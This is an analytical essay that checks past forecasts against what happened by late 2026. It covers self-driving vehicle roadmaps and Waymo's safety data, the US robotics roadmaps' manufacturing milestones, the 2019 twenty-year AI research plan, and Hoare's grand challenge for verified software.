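ERTRAC's roadmap forecasts "market introduction of highly automated vehicles by 2020-2025". Its charts of research, regulation and industrial work run to 2025 and include Level 3 cars, Level 3 long-distance trucks and Level 4 or 5 urban transport by that year. A longer chart, to 2030, includes fully automated trucks, with a note that their timing is only a rough estimate. ERTRAC postponed estimating how likely each path was. Governments were at least as optimistic. Japan aimed for highly automated driving on its highways by 2020, and France wanted its industry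 to have autonomous cars on the market before then.

The roadmap also lists eight challenges:

1. sensing the surroundings
2. demonstrating reliability and safety
3. changing the law
4. winning public acceptance
5. keeping drivers attentive
6. agreeing on common tests
7. preparing roads and communications
8. manufacturing at scale

The list is good, and its legal warning proved especially sound. In 2017 Audi announced a Level 3 system for traffic jams, but European rules did not yet allow it, and the company dropped it in 2020. The international regulation that permitted such systems took effect in 2021.

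### Scoring the forecasts in 2026

Underwood used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. After three rounds, the panel agreed fairly closely on most dates.

| System | Median forecast | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shuttle for campuses and similar places | 2016 | 2015–2017 | On sale by 2016, usually with an attendant aboard |
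| Freeway driving with a human as backup (Level 3) | 2018 | 2017–2019 | Mainly slow-traffic versions, from 2021 |
| Freeway driving without that backup (Level 4) | 2019 | 2018–2022 | Waymo taxis from 2025, with suspensions in 2026 |
| Truck platoons that steer themselves | 2020 | 2019–2022 | Trials only |
| Freeways and ordinary streets (Level 4) | 2025 | 2024–2028 | Waymo taxis from 2025, in limited areas |
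| Everywhere (Level 5) | 2030 | 2025–2035 | Not due |

The forecast for 2025 was more accurate than most of those for earlier years. Underwood defined the predicted system as one that could handle highways and some streets within geographical limits, and Waymo began taking members of the public on freeways in November 2025. The match is imperfect because the panel imagined a private car with someone in the driving seat, and some of the survey's wording implies rural roads too. Agreement between experts was a poor guide to accuracy, as they agreed closely about platooning, which never became a regular service. Two larger groups of conference attendees gave similar dates, but they had already seen the panel's answers, so theirs were not independent confirmation.

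Level 3 cars reached customers late and in small numbers. Honda leased 100 in Japan from 2021, and in 2022 Mercedes-Benz began selling a system in Germany that worked in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h but left the system out of its revised S-Class in early 2026, after weak demand. International rules have allowed Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h since 2023, so the law alone cannot explain why ERTRAC's "Highway Chauffeur" did not reach the market.

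**Platooning** failed mainly for economic reasons. Daimler dropped it in 2019 after its American tests saved less fuel than the company had expected. When another vehicle cut in, the trucks had to separate, and they then used much of the fuel they had saved to accelerate and close the gap. In 2021 an EU project drove trucks from seven manufacturers in one platoon, as ERTRAC had recommended. This showed that the technology could work, but not that hauliers would want it.

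Automated shuttles arrived when ERTRAC had predicted but did not spread as it had hoped. Many towns and campuses tried them, usually at little more than cycling speed and with an attendant who could take over. The attendant's wages cancelled most of the savings from automation. The American shuttle maker Local Motors closed in 2022, and the French maker Navya entered receivership in 2023.

Driverless trucks are still at an early stage outside mines. In 2020, the Computing Community Consortium cited TuSimple's tests between Phoenix and Houston as a sign of progress. In 2021, the company drove a truck on an Arizona highway with nobody aboard, but it later closed its American business. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

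**Robotaxis** have done far better than any of these. ERTRAC's closest equivalent was a slow "last mile taxi" confined to a specially equipped area, while Underwood's panel treated the robotic taxi as an example of Level 5. Waymo operated at normal traffic speeds on ordinary streets, but only in areas it had mapped. It did not progress step by step from driver assistance, as ERTRAC's roadmap had laid out, and its cars do not depend on radio links with other vehicles or the roadside, which both the European and Michigan documents emphasised. Waymo's route was closer to the "revolutionary" path in another group's roadmap, described by ERTRAC, in which methods from robotics led directly to fully automated cars.

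### Waymo's safety record

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The comparison is between Waymo's crashes per mile and those of human drivers. In Waymo's published method, the human rate comes mainly from police records for the places where Waymo operates. Its researchers give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjust for crashes that people never report. They count Waymo's crashes regardless of who caused them. Human drivers in these cities have an injury crash every few hundred thousand miles, so Waymo's 270 million miles are more than enough to detect a large difference.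 Errors in the adjustments could change the 82% figure, but probably could not eliminate Waymo's advantage.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At the rate Christensen quoted, one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.7 fatal crashes over the same distance. Even if Waymo had recorded none, drivers with the human rate would do equally well by luck about 7% of the time (e^−2.7), which is just above the usual 5% threshold. The software also changed repeatedly over those miles. The result applies only to well-maintained cars in the places and weather in which Waymo chooses to operate, whereas the human drivers include people who are drunk or in old vehicles.

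A count of injuries also misses dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, so these events would not have worsened its injury figures. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

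### Rare situations and the pace of progress

Thrun said the DARPA contests had never tested construction zones, among other things. Nineteen years after the last contest, these zones still caused trouble for the most experienced company in the field. General Motors' Cruise ran into a rarer problem in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, as a Level 4 car normally should after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business the following year.

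The order in which services arrived also suggests that ordinary driving was not the main obstacle. Underwood explained that his panel expected self-driving on freeways years before city streets because freeway traffic flows in one direction, without junctions or pedestrians. Waymo opened a driverless service on city streets first and took about five more years to extend it to freeways. Freeways may well be easier to drive on, but failures there are more dangerous. A car that can't handle a situation can usually stop on a slow street, but stopping in a lane of fast traffic may cause a crash.

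Underwood recognised that making a car fail safely was a significant engineering challenge, but the panel's median dates for freeway driving with and without a human backup were only one year apart. The panel's biggest mistake was to underestimate how much longer it would take to remove the human backup. Carmakers have sold millions of cars that steer and control their speed on freeways under supervision, but very few that let the driver stop watching.

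Safety evidence was slow to arrive partly because it requires so much driving. Ruling out a fatal crash rate as high as that of human drivers takes about 300 million miles, roughly 700 times the distance in Google's 2015 report. No company could plausibly drive that far with a small test fleet. Waymo gathered most of its evidence by running a service, so it had to start carrying passengers before it could know its fatal crash rate.

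This explanation fits robotaxis best. Platooning and shuttles struggled for commercial reasons, even with people aboard to handle unusual cases. Level 3 cars had both problems, since the system worked on so few journeys that buyers saw little value in it.

ERTRAC came closest to predicting how difficult it would be to show that automated cars are safe. Two of its eight challenges concerned safety evidence, and it asked which tests and performance measures were right for automated driving. It had no answer, but still expected products between 2020 and 2025. The 2013 American roadmap required cars to be as safe as human-driven ones but did not propose how to measure this. By 2016, Christensen was stressing that human drivers travel 100 million miles between fatal accidents. The 2020 roadmap stated that a car that failed to detect a person in front of it 1% of the time would be unacceptable.

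None of ERTRAC's eight challenges covers remote assistance, the main way companies now handle situations that the software cannot resolve. When a Waymo car's software cannot determine how to proceed, the car can contact a remote employee, who answers a question or suggests a path. The Computing Community Consortium called for "large-scale remote presence systems" to monitor vehicles and respond to emergencies in September 2020, only a month before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public.

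## The US robotics roadmaps and the 2019 roadmap for AI research

The manufacturing chapter of *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics*, which included the driving goals, also set dates for robot hands, setting up assembly lines, robots that work beside people, and factory designs that engineers could prove correct. Researchers have published three more editions since 2013, so we can follow a goal across editions and see whether its date held. In 2019 a related group wrote a twenty-year plan for AI research in general, shortly before large language models changed the field.

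### Five editions and a funding programme

In 2006 senior American roboticists asked the Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists agree on research priorities, to support a national plan. Federal robotics programmes were scattered across agencies with little cohesion, according to *A National Roadmap for Robotics* (Christensen, 2009). The organisers chose participants from an open call for two-page proposals and held four workshops in summer 2008. In May 2009 Christensen presented the results to a new congressional caucus on robotics. The other three speakers had ties to robot companies. One was Rodney Brooks, whose start-up later sold the factory robot Baxter.

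The first edition's clearest success was a political one, the National Robotics Initiative, which the Obama administration launched in 2011 to fund research on robots that work with people. Accounts of its size differ. Christensen and colleagues counted 61 projects in the first year, at over $40 million a year, and more than 200 afterwards, worth over $150 million. Later in 2016, Christensen told Xconomy that the initiative had provided about $400 million. The 2024 edition gives an annual budget of more than $100 million. The larger figures may include related spending by the partner agencies, but none of the three accounts explains the difference.

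| Edition | Who took part | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | More than 140 people by Christensen's count, 120 by the 2020 edition's | Productivity after the financial crisis |
| 2013 | More than 160 people at five workshops | Robots outside factories, after the Fukushima accident |
| 2016 | More than 150 contributors | Bringing manufacturing back to the United States |
| 2020 | 79 people at three workshops and a drafting meeting | The economy after COVID-19 |
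| 2024 | Three workshops, drawing on about 120 short papers | Advances in AI, a labour shortage and sustainability |

The roadmap's main concern changed with the news, as we'd expect of a document partly meant to persuade Congress. But its editors also wanted to forecast. *Mid-Cycle National Roadmap Update*, a 2023 slide deck by Yanco and Christensen, described the roadmap as "trying to be an accurate estimator" of how people use robots. It seems fair to judge the roadmap by its accuracy, although the 2013 milestones were conditional on investment.

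### The factory milestones of 2013

| Goal | Due | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A simple hand with few independent joints grasps objects reliably | 2018 | Met for many objects; warehouses mostly use simpler grippers |
| A hand with ten or more independent joints also does limited manipulation | 2023 | Demonstrated by 2019; little regular use |
| A hand with nearly human touch handles the objects that factory workers handle | 2028 | Not due; unlikely on time |
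| Engineers set up a basic assembly operation for a new product in 24 hours | 2018 | Met for simple tasks |
| They do it in one eight-hour shift | 2023 | Met for simple tasks |
| They do it in one hour | 2028 | Not due; possible only for the simplest tasks |
| Factories widely use adaptable software limits to keep robots away from people | 2018 | Deployed |
| Robots respond properly when people do or don't follow the rules, without losing performance | 2023 | Partly met |
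| Robots adapt to people in places such as construction sites | 2028 | Not due; unlikely on time |
| Designs for making and assembling parts are provably correct | 2018 | Missed |
| Designs for whole supply chains are provably correct | 2023 | Missed |
| Designs for any product line are provably correct | 2028 | Not due; very unlikely |

The best evidence that robots can grasp comes from warehouses where, according to Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) in *Which AI for robotics?*, companies increasingly use AI-guided robots to pick and sort packages. They credit the Dex-Net project with resolving "bin picking", the old problem of lifting unfamiliar objects out of a jumbled pile. Dex-Net's researchers calculated which grasps would hold for thousands of 3D object models, then trained neural networks on the results. Better software for choosing where to grip turned out to matter more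 than a better hand, since most of these warehouse robots grip with a suction cup or two flat fingers, which are simpler than any hand in the roadmap.

OpenAI met the ten-joint goal early, at least in a demonstration. In October 2019 it showed a five-fingered robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube without putting it down. The hand succeeded only 20% of the time when the cube was fully scrambled, but the milestone required only "limited dexterous manipulation". The roadmap expected "novel mechanisms and actuators" to make this possible, but OpenAI used a hand that had been on sale since the 2000s and trained its controller in simulation.

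Touch has improved least. A human fingertip has about 241 nerve fibres per square centimetre, according to the 2024 edition, while a traditional robot may have only one sensor per joint. The 2020 and 2024 editions both describe commercial touch sensors as "largely unchanged over the last decade". In 2020 the Computing Community Consortium again set nearly human touch as a fifteen-year goal, which moved the target date from 2028 to 2035.

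Christensen had already said in 2016 that dexterous grippers were developing more slowly than expected. That year's edition called the lack of flexible grippers "a major limitation" (reproduced in Robotics Law Journal, 2016), and the 2020 edition used nearly the same words. This repetition is probably a considered judgement because, unlike the repeated driving goal, it matches what the editors were saying elsewhere.

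The 2020 edition also had better grasping goals. By 2025, cheap two-finger or suction grippers were to pick unfamiliar rigid objects with flat faces out of cluttered bins almost as reliably as people. Warehouses wanted this ability, and the goal was roughly met. The contributors proposed measuring grasping by rate, reliability and range, and gave the human rate as 500 attempts an hour so that buyers could compare a robot with it. They were cautious even about 2035, when they thought grippers might handle anything except "extremely adversarially-shaped" objects such as Apple's earbuds.

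**Setting up a line.** This goal has a number and a unit, but it is hard to score because timing starts with "a specified industrial robot arm, tooling and auxiliary material handling devices". If the tooling already exists, an engineer can often program a modern arm to move parts or drive screws within a day. Universal Robots, a Danish company, advertises that an untrained person can unpack one of its arms and program a simple task in under an hour.

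The 2013 contributors reported that designing and installing fixtures, conveyors, sensors and software typically cost several times as much as the robot. A line that needs new fixtures can still take weeks or months to build, and safety checks take more time. Nobody seems to have published a standard test of set-up time across factories, so the evidence probably doesn't support a firmer verdict than "met for simple tasks".

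The aim of faster set-up remained in the roadmaps through 2024, but only the 2013 version could be tested. The 2020 edition kept it as a research need without the hours and dates, and noted that operators could take days or weeks to master some systems. The 2024 edition called for robots that people could use without training. It listed programming among the reasons for the high upfront cost of robot arms and hands, and noted that programming for one task did not transfer well even to similar tasks.

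**Working beside people.** Factories traditionally put robot arms in cages. The 2018 milestone was certified software that limits where an arm can move, so that a factory can remove some of the cage or rearrange it easily. By then, major robot makers were selling such software, as well as collaborative robots, which limit their force so that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone. Christensen and colleagues put the collaborative robot market's growth at 50% a year in 2016, compared with 16% for traditional industrial robots.

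The 2020 edition overstated progress when it said there was "no longer a need for physical barriers" between robots and people on the factory floor. Collaborative robots made up only about a tenth of new industrial robots in 2023, and heavy or fast arms usually still need fences or scanners. Elsewhere, the same edition described the design of collaborative systems as "still in its infancy" and said nobody had a good solution for heavy loads.

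The 2023 milestone is only partly met because existing systems mostly detect where a person is. They don't detect whether the person is following the procedure, and they respond by slowing down or stopping, which prevents the "consistent performance" that the milestone required. Humanoid robots add a new difficulty because cutting the power, which makes an ordinary arm safer, makes a two-legged robot fall over. Early factory and warehouse deployments of humanoids have therefore mostly kept people out of the robots' work areas.

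The 2013 roadmap proposed a measure of safety here, which it had not done for driving. It would accept the risk of adding robots if the number of lost working days did not increase. It compared this with how people came to accept cars, and warned that "there is no foolproof system". The measure is practical for a factory with a long accident record. It works less well for a new kind of robot, because a few machines can run for years without a serious injury and still be more dangerous than the workers they replaced.

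**Provably correct factories** were the least realistic of the four goals. The contributors hoped for a mathematical model of manufacturing that would do for factories what Ted Codd's relational algebra had done for databases in 1970. Engineers could then prove a design free of certain faults before building it. Companies now test factory layouts in detailed simulations, which catch many mistakes but cover only the cases that someone runs.

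Elsewhere in its manufacturing chapter, the same document explained why the goal would be difficult. It said that engineers used formal methods mainly for spacecraft and commercial aircraft, because of the cost, and that these methods could not easily represent the assembly of parts. When two parts touch, slip or jam, the equations that govern them change abruptly, and a proof has to cover every combination of such changes. This warning apparently did not affect the milestone's date.

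By 2020, the tools for proving robots safe were still far from able to handle complex robots. One method is to calculate every state a robot could reach and check that none is dangerous. The 2020 edition reported that this worked only for systems with fairly simple equations, and that six dimensions were already "a stretch". A humanoid can have more than 40 joints, each with a position and a speed, which makes more than 80 dimensions. The 2024 edition still calls for ways to certify the safety of learned controllers, but it gives no date for achieving this.

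### Fewer dates and a lower ranking

The 2020 edition set new five-, ten- and fifteen-year goals for grasping, touch and legged robots. The 2024 edition's research sections on manipulation, perception, control and machine learning list problems and promising methods but no such goals. That may be a sensible response to how quickly AI was changing, but it makes the latest roadmap much harder to score than the 2013 one.

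In 2023, Yanco and Christensen told an audience that the United States was "falling behind (big-time)". The Computing Community Consortium reported in 2024 that the country had fallen from fourth in the world in adopting industrial robots in 2009 to tenth, and that China had bought 52% of all robots sold the year before. The National Robotics Initiative had ended, and the congressional caucus had not been active since May 2019. The editors concluded that robotics no longer appeared to be a national priority and asked for it to be made one again, with a single funding programme across agencies.

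American factories kept buying robots even though the country's ranking fell. In 2020 the editors had written that the country was using more robots than ever and that the market was growing by over 10% a year, but other countries grew faster. The ranking also isn't a good test of the research goals, since a factory in any country can buy a robot that American researchers helped to design. It does show that the roadmap's influence on government was temporary. The first edition led to a funding programme within about two years, but the programme ended despite three updates to the roadmap.

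### From hand-built models to learned policies

For most of the period these roadmaps cover, engineers controlled robots with models they built by hand. They wrote equations for how the robot moved, measured the objects around it, and used a planning program to search for a safe sequence of movements. This works very well in a car factory, where every part arrives in the same place, but badly in a kitchen, where nobody has measured the objects and many of them bend.

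The main alternative is to learn a policy, a rule that chooses the robot's next action based on what it senses. Researchers now train policies in three main ways, often combining them.

- **Demonstration.** A person performs the task or steers the robot through it, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded movements. This can work with few examples, but someone has to provide them, and the policy may fail in situations that the demonstrations did not cover.
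- **Simulation.** The policy controls many simulated copies of the robot and receives a numerical reward for doing well. Over millions of attempts, training favours the actions that earn more reward. Researchers vary the simulated friction, weights and other conditions at random, so that the policy still works when the real world differs from the simulator.
- **Vision-language-action models.** Researchers start with a large model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots. It takes in a camera image and a written instruction and produces a movement.

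Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is a simple example of the last method. Its researchers divided each part of an arm's movement, such as its shift to the left or right, into 256 steps and wrote the steps as numbers. The model could then produce a movement the same way it produced a sentence. After each movement, it processed a new image and produced the next movement, one to five times a second depending on the model's size. Because it had learned from the internet what many objects look like, it could follow some instructions about things that never appeared in its robot data. Many later models produce smooth movements directly and run much faster.

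The 2013 roadmap anticipated part of this. Its section on learning in factories proposed that a robot watch a person perform a task several times, then practise it and compare its results with the person's. The contributors hoped this would reduce the cost of fixtures. They did not mention neural networks or training in simulation in that section, and they treated learning as one technology among ten. The roadmap also has a section on "cloud" robotics, in which robots share data and computing over a network, so the contributors did not entirely miss the value of pooled data.

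By 2016, Christensen and colleagues recognised that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had raised image recognition to "a new level of performance". They saw limited progress in turning data into useful action, and still thought the biggest challenge was processing data with models for real-time control. They also noted that a network that could beat the world champion at Go could not beat a five-year-old at noughts and crosses. This criticism of AlphaGo was fair, but it poorly predicted what later networks would do.

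The 2020 edition had a separate section on learning, which called for tempering "exuberance" about it because robots needed too many trials to learn on real hardware and the gap between simulators and real robots was "vast". It set modest goals of steady improvement on defined tasks in fairly constrained settings by 2025 and large, realistic datasets by 2030. For 2035, it described robots working smoothly alongside people, with Level 5 driving as the example.

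Both of the nearer goals now look too cautious. In 2023 a large group of laboratories pooled recordings of more than a million robot movements from 22 kinds of robot. The main result, according to Billard and colleagues, was that a policy trained on the combined data could do better at a task than one trained only on data from the robot performing it. A few months later the 2024 edition stated that large datasets for robotics "do not yet exist". This was true compared with the text used to train a language model, but a million recordings was enormous by the standards of robotics.

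The 2024 editors reported that some AI researchers expected good robot control to emerge once models had enough video, sound and touch data, but the editors could not see how anyone would afford to collect it. Simulation might supply the data instead, although most practitioners still found "large surprises" when they moved from simulation to real robots. The editors were much more confident that language models would let people instruct robots by talking to them.

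Billard and colleagues argue that physical robots should combine learning with knowledge of mechanics and with control methods that come with guarantees, because a robot that fails can hurt someone. They don't think learning will replace the older methods entirely. Many current robots already combine the two, with a learned policy choosing where to move and a conventional controller driving the motors. So the methods changed a great deal for perception and for choosing actions, but less for controlling individual joints.

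### Walking and handling objects

Legged robots have gained the most from training in simulation. The 2020 edition described robots that mostly had no autonomy, that people steered with hobby radio controllers, and that, by anecdotal accounts, broke down every four to six hours. Its goal for 2025 was a legged robot that could survive a fall from a three-foot platform and get up, walk for five hours at 0.8 metres per second on level ground, and find its own way across a campus. By then, companies and laboratories had demonstrated most of these abilities, though usually with four-legged robots and not all in one machine.

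Two-legged robots have improved quickly too. Falls were common in DARPA's Robotics Challenge in 2015. In April 2025 a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in about two hours and forty minutes, an average of 2.2 metres per second. It needed fresh batteries during the race and had people running beside it, and most of the other robots did not finish.

A few years before that race, *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers, 2023) surveyed people involved in RoboCup, a robot competition whose long-term goal is to beat the human football world champions in 2050. The 39 respondents ranked locomotion first among twelve research topics for both importance and difficulty, and computer vision eleventh for difficulty. The median respondent expected the first full match between humans and robots in 2040, and 27 of the 39 thought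 humans would win in 2050.

Manipulation was not among the twelve topics, and footballers other than the goalkeeper rarely need it, so the responses are not evidence of a failed forecast that walking would be harder than using hands. Respondents also named locomotion most often in their own words, before they saw the list, but they were thinking about humanoids in a football community. They may still be right about football, because sprinting, turning and tackling against professionals is much harder than jogging along a closed road. The sample was also small, and 17 of the respondents were students.

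Handling objects is now the bigger obstacle to ordinary work. In 2024, Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit began paid work in a Georgia warehouse, where it moves plastic bins of a standard shape. When the company 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid in October 2025, it planned for remote staff to guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Robots using models trained on demonstrations can fold laundry and clear tables in homes that were not in their training data, but they are slower than people and make mistakes that a person would not.

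Walking improved first partly because success is easy to measure. A researcher can reward a simulated robot for moving at the right speed without falling, but it is much harder to write a reward for tidying a room. A walking robot also mostly touches the ground, whereas a kitchen robot has to handle bags, cables, wet plates and food. Billard and colleagues note that simulators are especially poor at modeling contact forces and surfaces that deform. A walking robot can tolerate some error in how its foot lands, but a similar error in a fingertip can make a robot drop a plate, and the touch sensors that might correct it have barely improved.

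### The twenty-year plan for AI

In the autumn of 2018 the Computing Community Consortium began a similar exercise for AI, led by Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, the president and president-elect of the main American AI society. They held three workshops that winter and a public meeting at the society's conference, and more than a hundred researchers took part (Computing Community Consortium, 2019). Their advisers on *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) included Henrik Christensen and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for work on AI safety.

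The plan grouped its research priorities under three themes.

- **Integrated intelligence** meant combining separate AI skills into one system, adapting general abilities to particular uses, building shared stores of knowledge that machines could read, and learning from the study of human minds.
- **Meaningful interaction** meant AI that could work in teams with people, communicate through speech and images, and behave in ways that users could trust and correct.
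- **Self-aware learning** meant systems that could judge their own uncertainty, learn from small amounts of data or from instruction, use prior knowledge, and act in real time.

The executive summary by Gil and Selman (2019) appeared in March, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The priorities under the three themes do not include training larger language models on more text. This was the plan's most important omission, because researchers have since used that method to achieve much of what the themes called for. The plan covered twenty years, to about 2039, so anything researchers had achieved by 2026 came early.

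| Goal | In late 2026 | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Combine separate skills in one system | Largely met for work on a computer | One large model trained on many kinds of data, which also uses software tools |
| Build shared stores of knowledge that machines can read | Not met as described | Models absorb knowledge from ordinary text |
| Communicate through speech, images and text | Met | The same large models, trained on sound and images too |
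| Learn from a few examples or from instruction | Met for many tasks | Very large amounts of training beforehand |
| Let users correct a system's behaviour | Partly met | Written instructions and training on human feedback |
| Judge uncertainty reliably | Not met | Partial methods only |
| Sense and act in the physical world in real time | Partly met | Simulation, demonstrations and vision-language-action models |

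These verdicts are lenient, because the goals are broad and have no agreed test. The verdict on learning from a few examples also depends on whether we count the training data. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a language model could pick up many new tasks from a handful of examples in its instructions, which meets the plan's goal if we count only the examples the user supplies. But the model could do this only because it had first trained on hundreds of billions of words, which is nearly the opposite of the research a reader in 2019 would have expected to fund for this goal.

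For integration, Gil and Selman wanted principles for combining modules, each with its own skill. Researchers instead trained one network to do many things, then let it use search engines, calculators and other programs. These tools are modules of a kind, so the plan was partly right about the design, but it was wrong about where most of the progress would come from.

Most of the goals that remain open concern assurance. A model can explain a subject well and still give a false answer in the same confident tone, and a correction that works in one conversation may not work in the next. The 2019 roadmap was right to list uncertainty and trust as separate research problems, because larger models improved what AI systems could do much more than they improved people's ability to know when to rely on those systems.

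Gil and Selman's summary also repeated a forecast that a "trillion dollar AI industry" would quadruple in three years. Nobody can check this forecast without knowing what counts as the AI industry, because a figure for companies that sell AI would be far smaller than one for all the business that AI supports.

The plan's recommendations about resources have held up better than the research path it proposed. It called for national research centres and for open data and computing that universities could share. The National Science Foundation opened a competition for AI research institutes in October 2019, two months after the full plan came out, so officials had probably been preparing the competition already. In 2024 the foundation began a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing and data. By then, training a leading language model cost far more than a university could afford.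 The 2024 robotics roadmap's editors supported the programme but complained that its planners had not involved enough roboticists.

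## The grand challenge to build verified software

The 2013 robotics roadmap called for engineers to prove a factory design free of certain faults before building it. Ten years earlier Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist at Microsoft, had proposed much the same for software. An ordinary compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. Hoare wanted a "verifying compiler" that would also prove, before the program ran, that it had the properties its programmer had stated. A computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification is called formal verification.

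Hoare traced the idea to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing and acknowledged that researchers had abandoned it in the 1970s. He thought it had become feasible because computers were faster, automatic proof tools had improved greatly, and open-source software gave researchers real code to practise on.

### A proof about three lines of code

A test checks a program on one input, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

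```
i := 0;  s := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1;  s := s + i
```

The precondition states what must be true before the program starts, here that *n* is a whole number and *n* ≥ 0. The postcondition states what must be true when the program finishes, here that *s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Since the loop can run any number of times, the compiler cannot check each pass separately. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. Here the invariant is *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2 and *i* ≤ *n*.

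1. At the start *i* and *s* are both 0, so the equation holds, and the precondition gives 0 ≤ *n*.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and *i* < *n*, so the loop runs again. It raises *i* to *i* + 1 and *s* to *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1), which equals (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2. That is the same equation for the new *i*, which is still no larger than *n*.
3. The loop stops when *i* is no longer less than *n*. Since *i* ≤ *n*, the two must be equal, so *s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

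The loop does stop, because *n* − *i* falls by one on each pass.

Without the precondition, the proof fails. If *n* is −3, the loop never runs and *s* stays at 0, but the formula gives 3. Hoare warned that many proofs would fail only because nobody had written down an obvious condition.

The proof also assumes that numbers can grow without limit. If the computer stores *s* as an ordinary 32-bit integer, the sum becomes too large at *n* = 65,536. Woodcock (2019) recalled in *Verification Challenges* that a simple arithmetic error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, although engineers had tested the software extensively for Ariane 4.

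### The plan for a million lines

Hoare's test of success was that a verifying compiler would become a standard part of some widely used programming toolset, after researchers had tried it on millions of lines of open-source code. He later wrote in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (Hoare, 2005) that he hoped to finish within fifty years of Jim King's original proposal for such a tool, which left fifteen years.

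Hoare and Misra (2005) turned the idea into a project plan in *Verified software*. They expected the project to take more than a thousand person-years and to produce a public repository of over a million lines of verified code within twenty years. The repository would include hundreds of programs, from smart-card software to parts of a web server. They proposed to track the total lines of code, the longest verified module, the level of verification, and the range of applications and programming features.

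Two years later, Hoare, Misra and colleagues (2007), in *The Verified Software Initiative*, set out a fifteen-year programme with three strands:

- **Theory:** a comprehensive account of the features that practical programs use.
- **Tools:** a coherent set of programs that automate the theory and can handle industrial software.
- **Experiments:** realistic verified programs that could replace unverified ones and stay verified as they changed.

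Shankar, who co-wrote the manifesto, tied the million-line goal to these fifteen years in his slides *The Verified Software Initiative*, moving the goal's date from 2025 to 2022.

Few roadmaps of the period are as easy to check as this one, and the main ambiguity is in the word "verified". Hoare and Misra recognised several levels of verification, from avoiding particular errors such as buffer overflows, through never crashing, to doing everything the specification requires. Verifying a million lines of code at the lowest level is far easier than at the highest. An analyser called Astrée had already proved in 2003, without human help, that 132,000 lines of Airbus flight-control code contained no errors of certain kinds.

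### Mondex and the other pilot projects

Woodcock, who helped lead the British part of the challenge, lists seven pilot projects, which covered a NASA file store, a small operating system, radio spectrum auctions, a heart pacemaker, an identity-checking station, Microsoft's Hyper-V and the Mondex payment card.

Mondex was a smart card that held electronic money. NatWest, the British bank behind it, needed to know that nobody could create money, for instance by pulling out a card halfway through a payment. Its engineers wrote 400 pages of specification, design and proof by hand, and found a bug in a secondary protocol in the process. In 1996 Mondex became the first commercial product to reach E6, the top level of the European security standard, although outside evaluators found an unproved assumption. Its developers thought that checking such a large proof by computer would cost too much with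 the tools of the time.

The pilot project tested that judgement. Research groups applied 18 different tools and notations to Mondex, and in 2006 a team at the University of Augsburg checked most of the proof by computer and found small errors in the handwritten version. The task had gone from impractical to feasible in ten years. But the proof rested on the assumption that the card's cryptography worked, so it did not cover every way to forge money.

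Hyper-V, which lets one computer run several operating systems, was much harder to verify. It had 5,000 lines of assembly code and 100,000 lines of C that ran many operations at once. Microsoft's engineers had written it for speed, without considering how it might be verified. Researchers annotated the code with conditions and invariants, and a program called Z3 searched for the proofs. The project ended in 2010 with only part of the code verified, but many later verification tools rely on Z3. One of Z3's two main authors, Leonardo de Moura, later created Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

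### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified programs came from separate teams. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Researchers in Sydney completed its main proof in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

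The proof shows that the C code does only what the specification allows. The kernel therefore has no buffer overflows and never gets stuck in an endless loop. Later proofs showed that a program cannot read or alter another program's data without permission, and that for some processors the compiled kernel matches the C code.

These results assume that the hardware behaves as the researchers modelled it, and that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly are correct. The proofs also don't rule out leaks through timing, where one program learns a secret from how long another takes. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, which extract secrets from ordinary processors in this way.

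At seL4's rate of 435 lines per person-year, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, more than twice what Hoare and Misra estimated for their whole project. This figure is too high, because some of the time on seL4 went into tools that later projects could reuse, and most of the million lines did not need such a complete proof. But it helps explain why nobody carried out a hundred projects like seL4.

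CompCert, a C compiler developed by a French team led by Xavier Leroy, has a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source program requires. It is a verified compiler, which differs from Hoare's verifying compiler. The proof guarantees an accurate translation, so CompCert will faithfully translate a program full of mistakes. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

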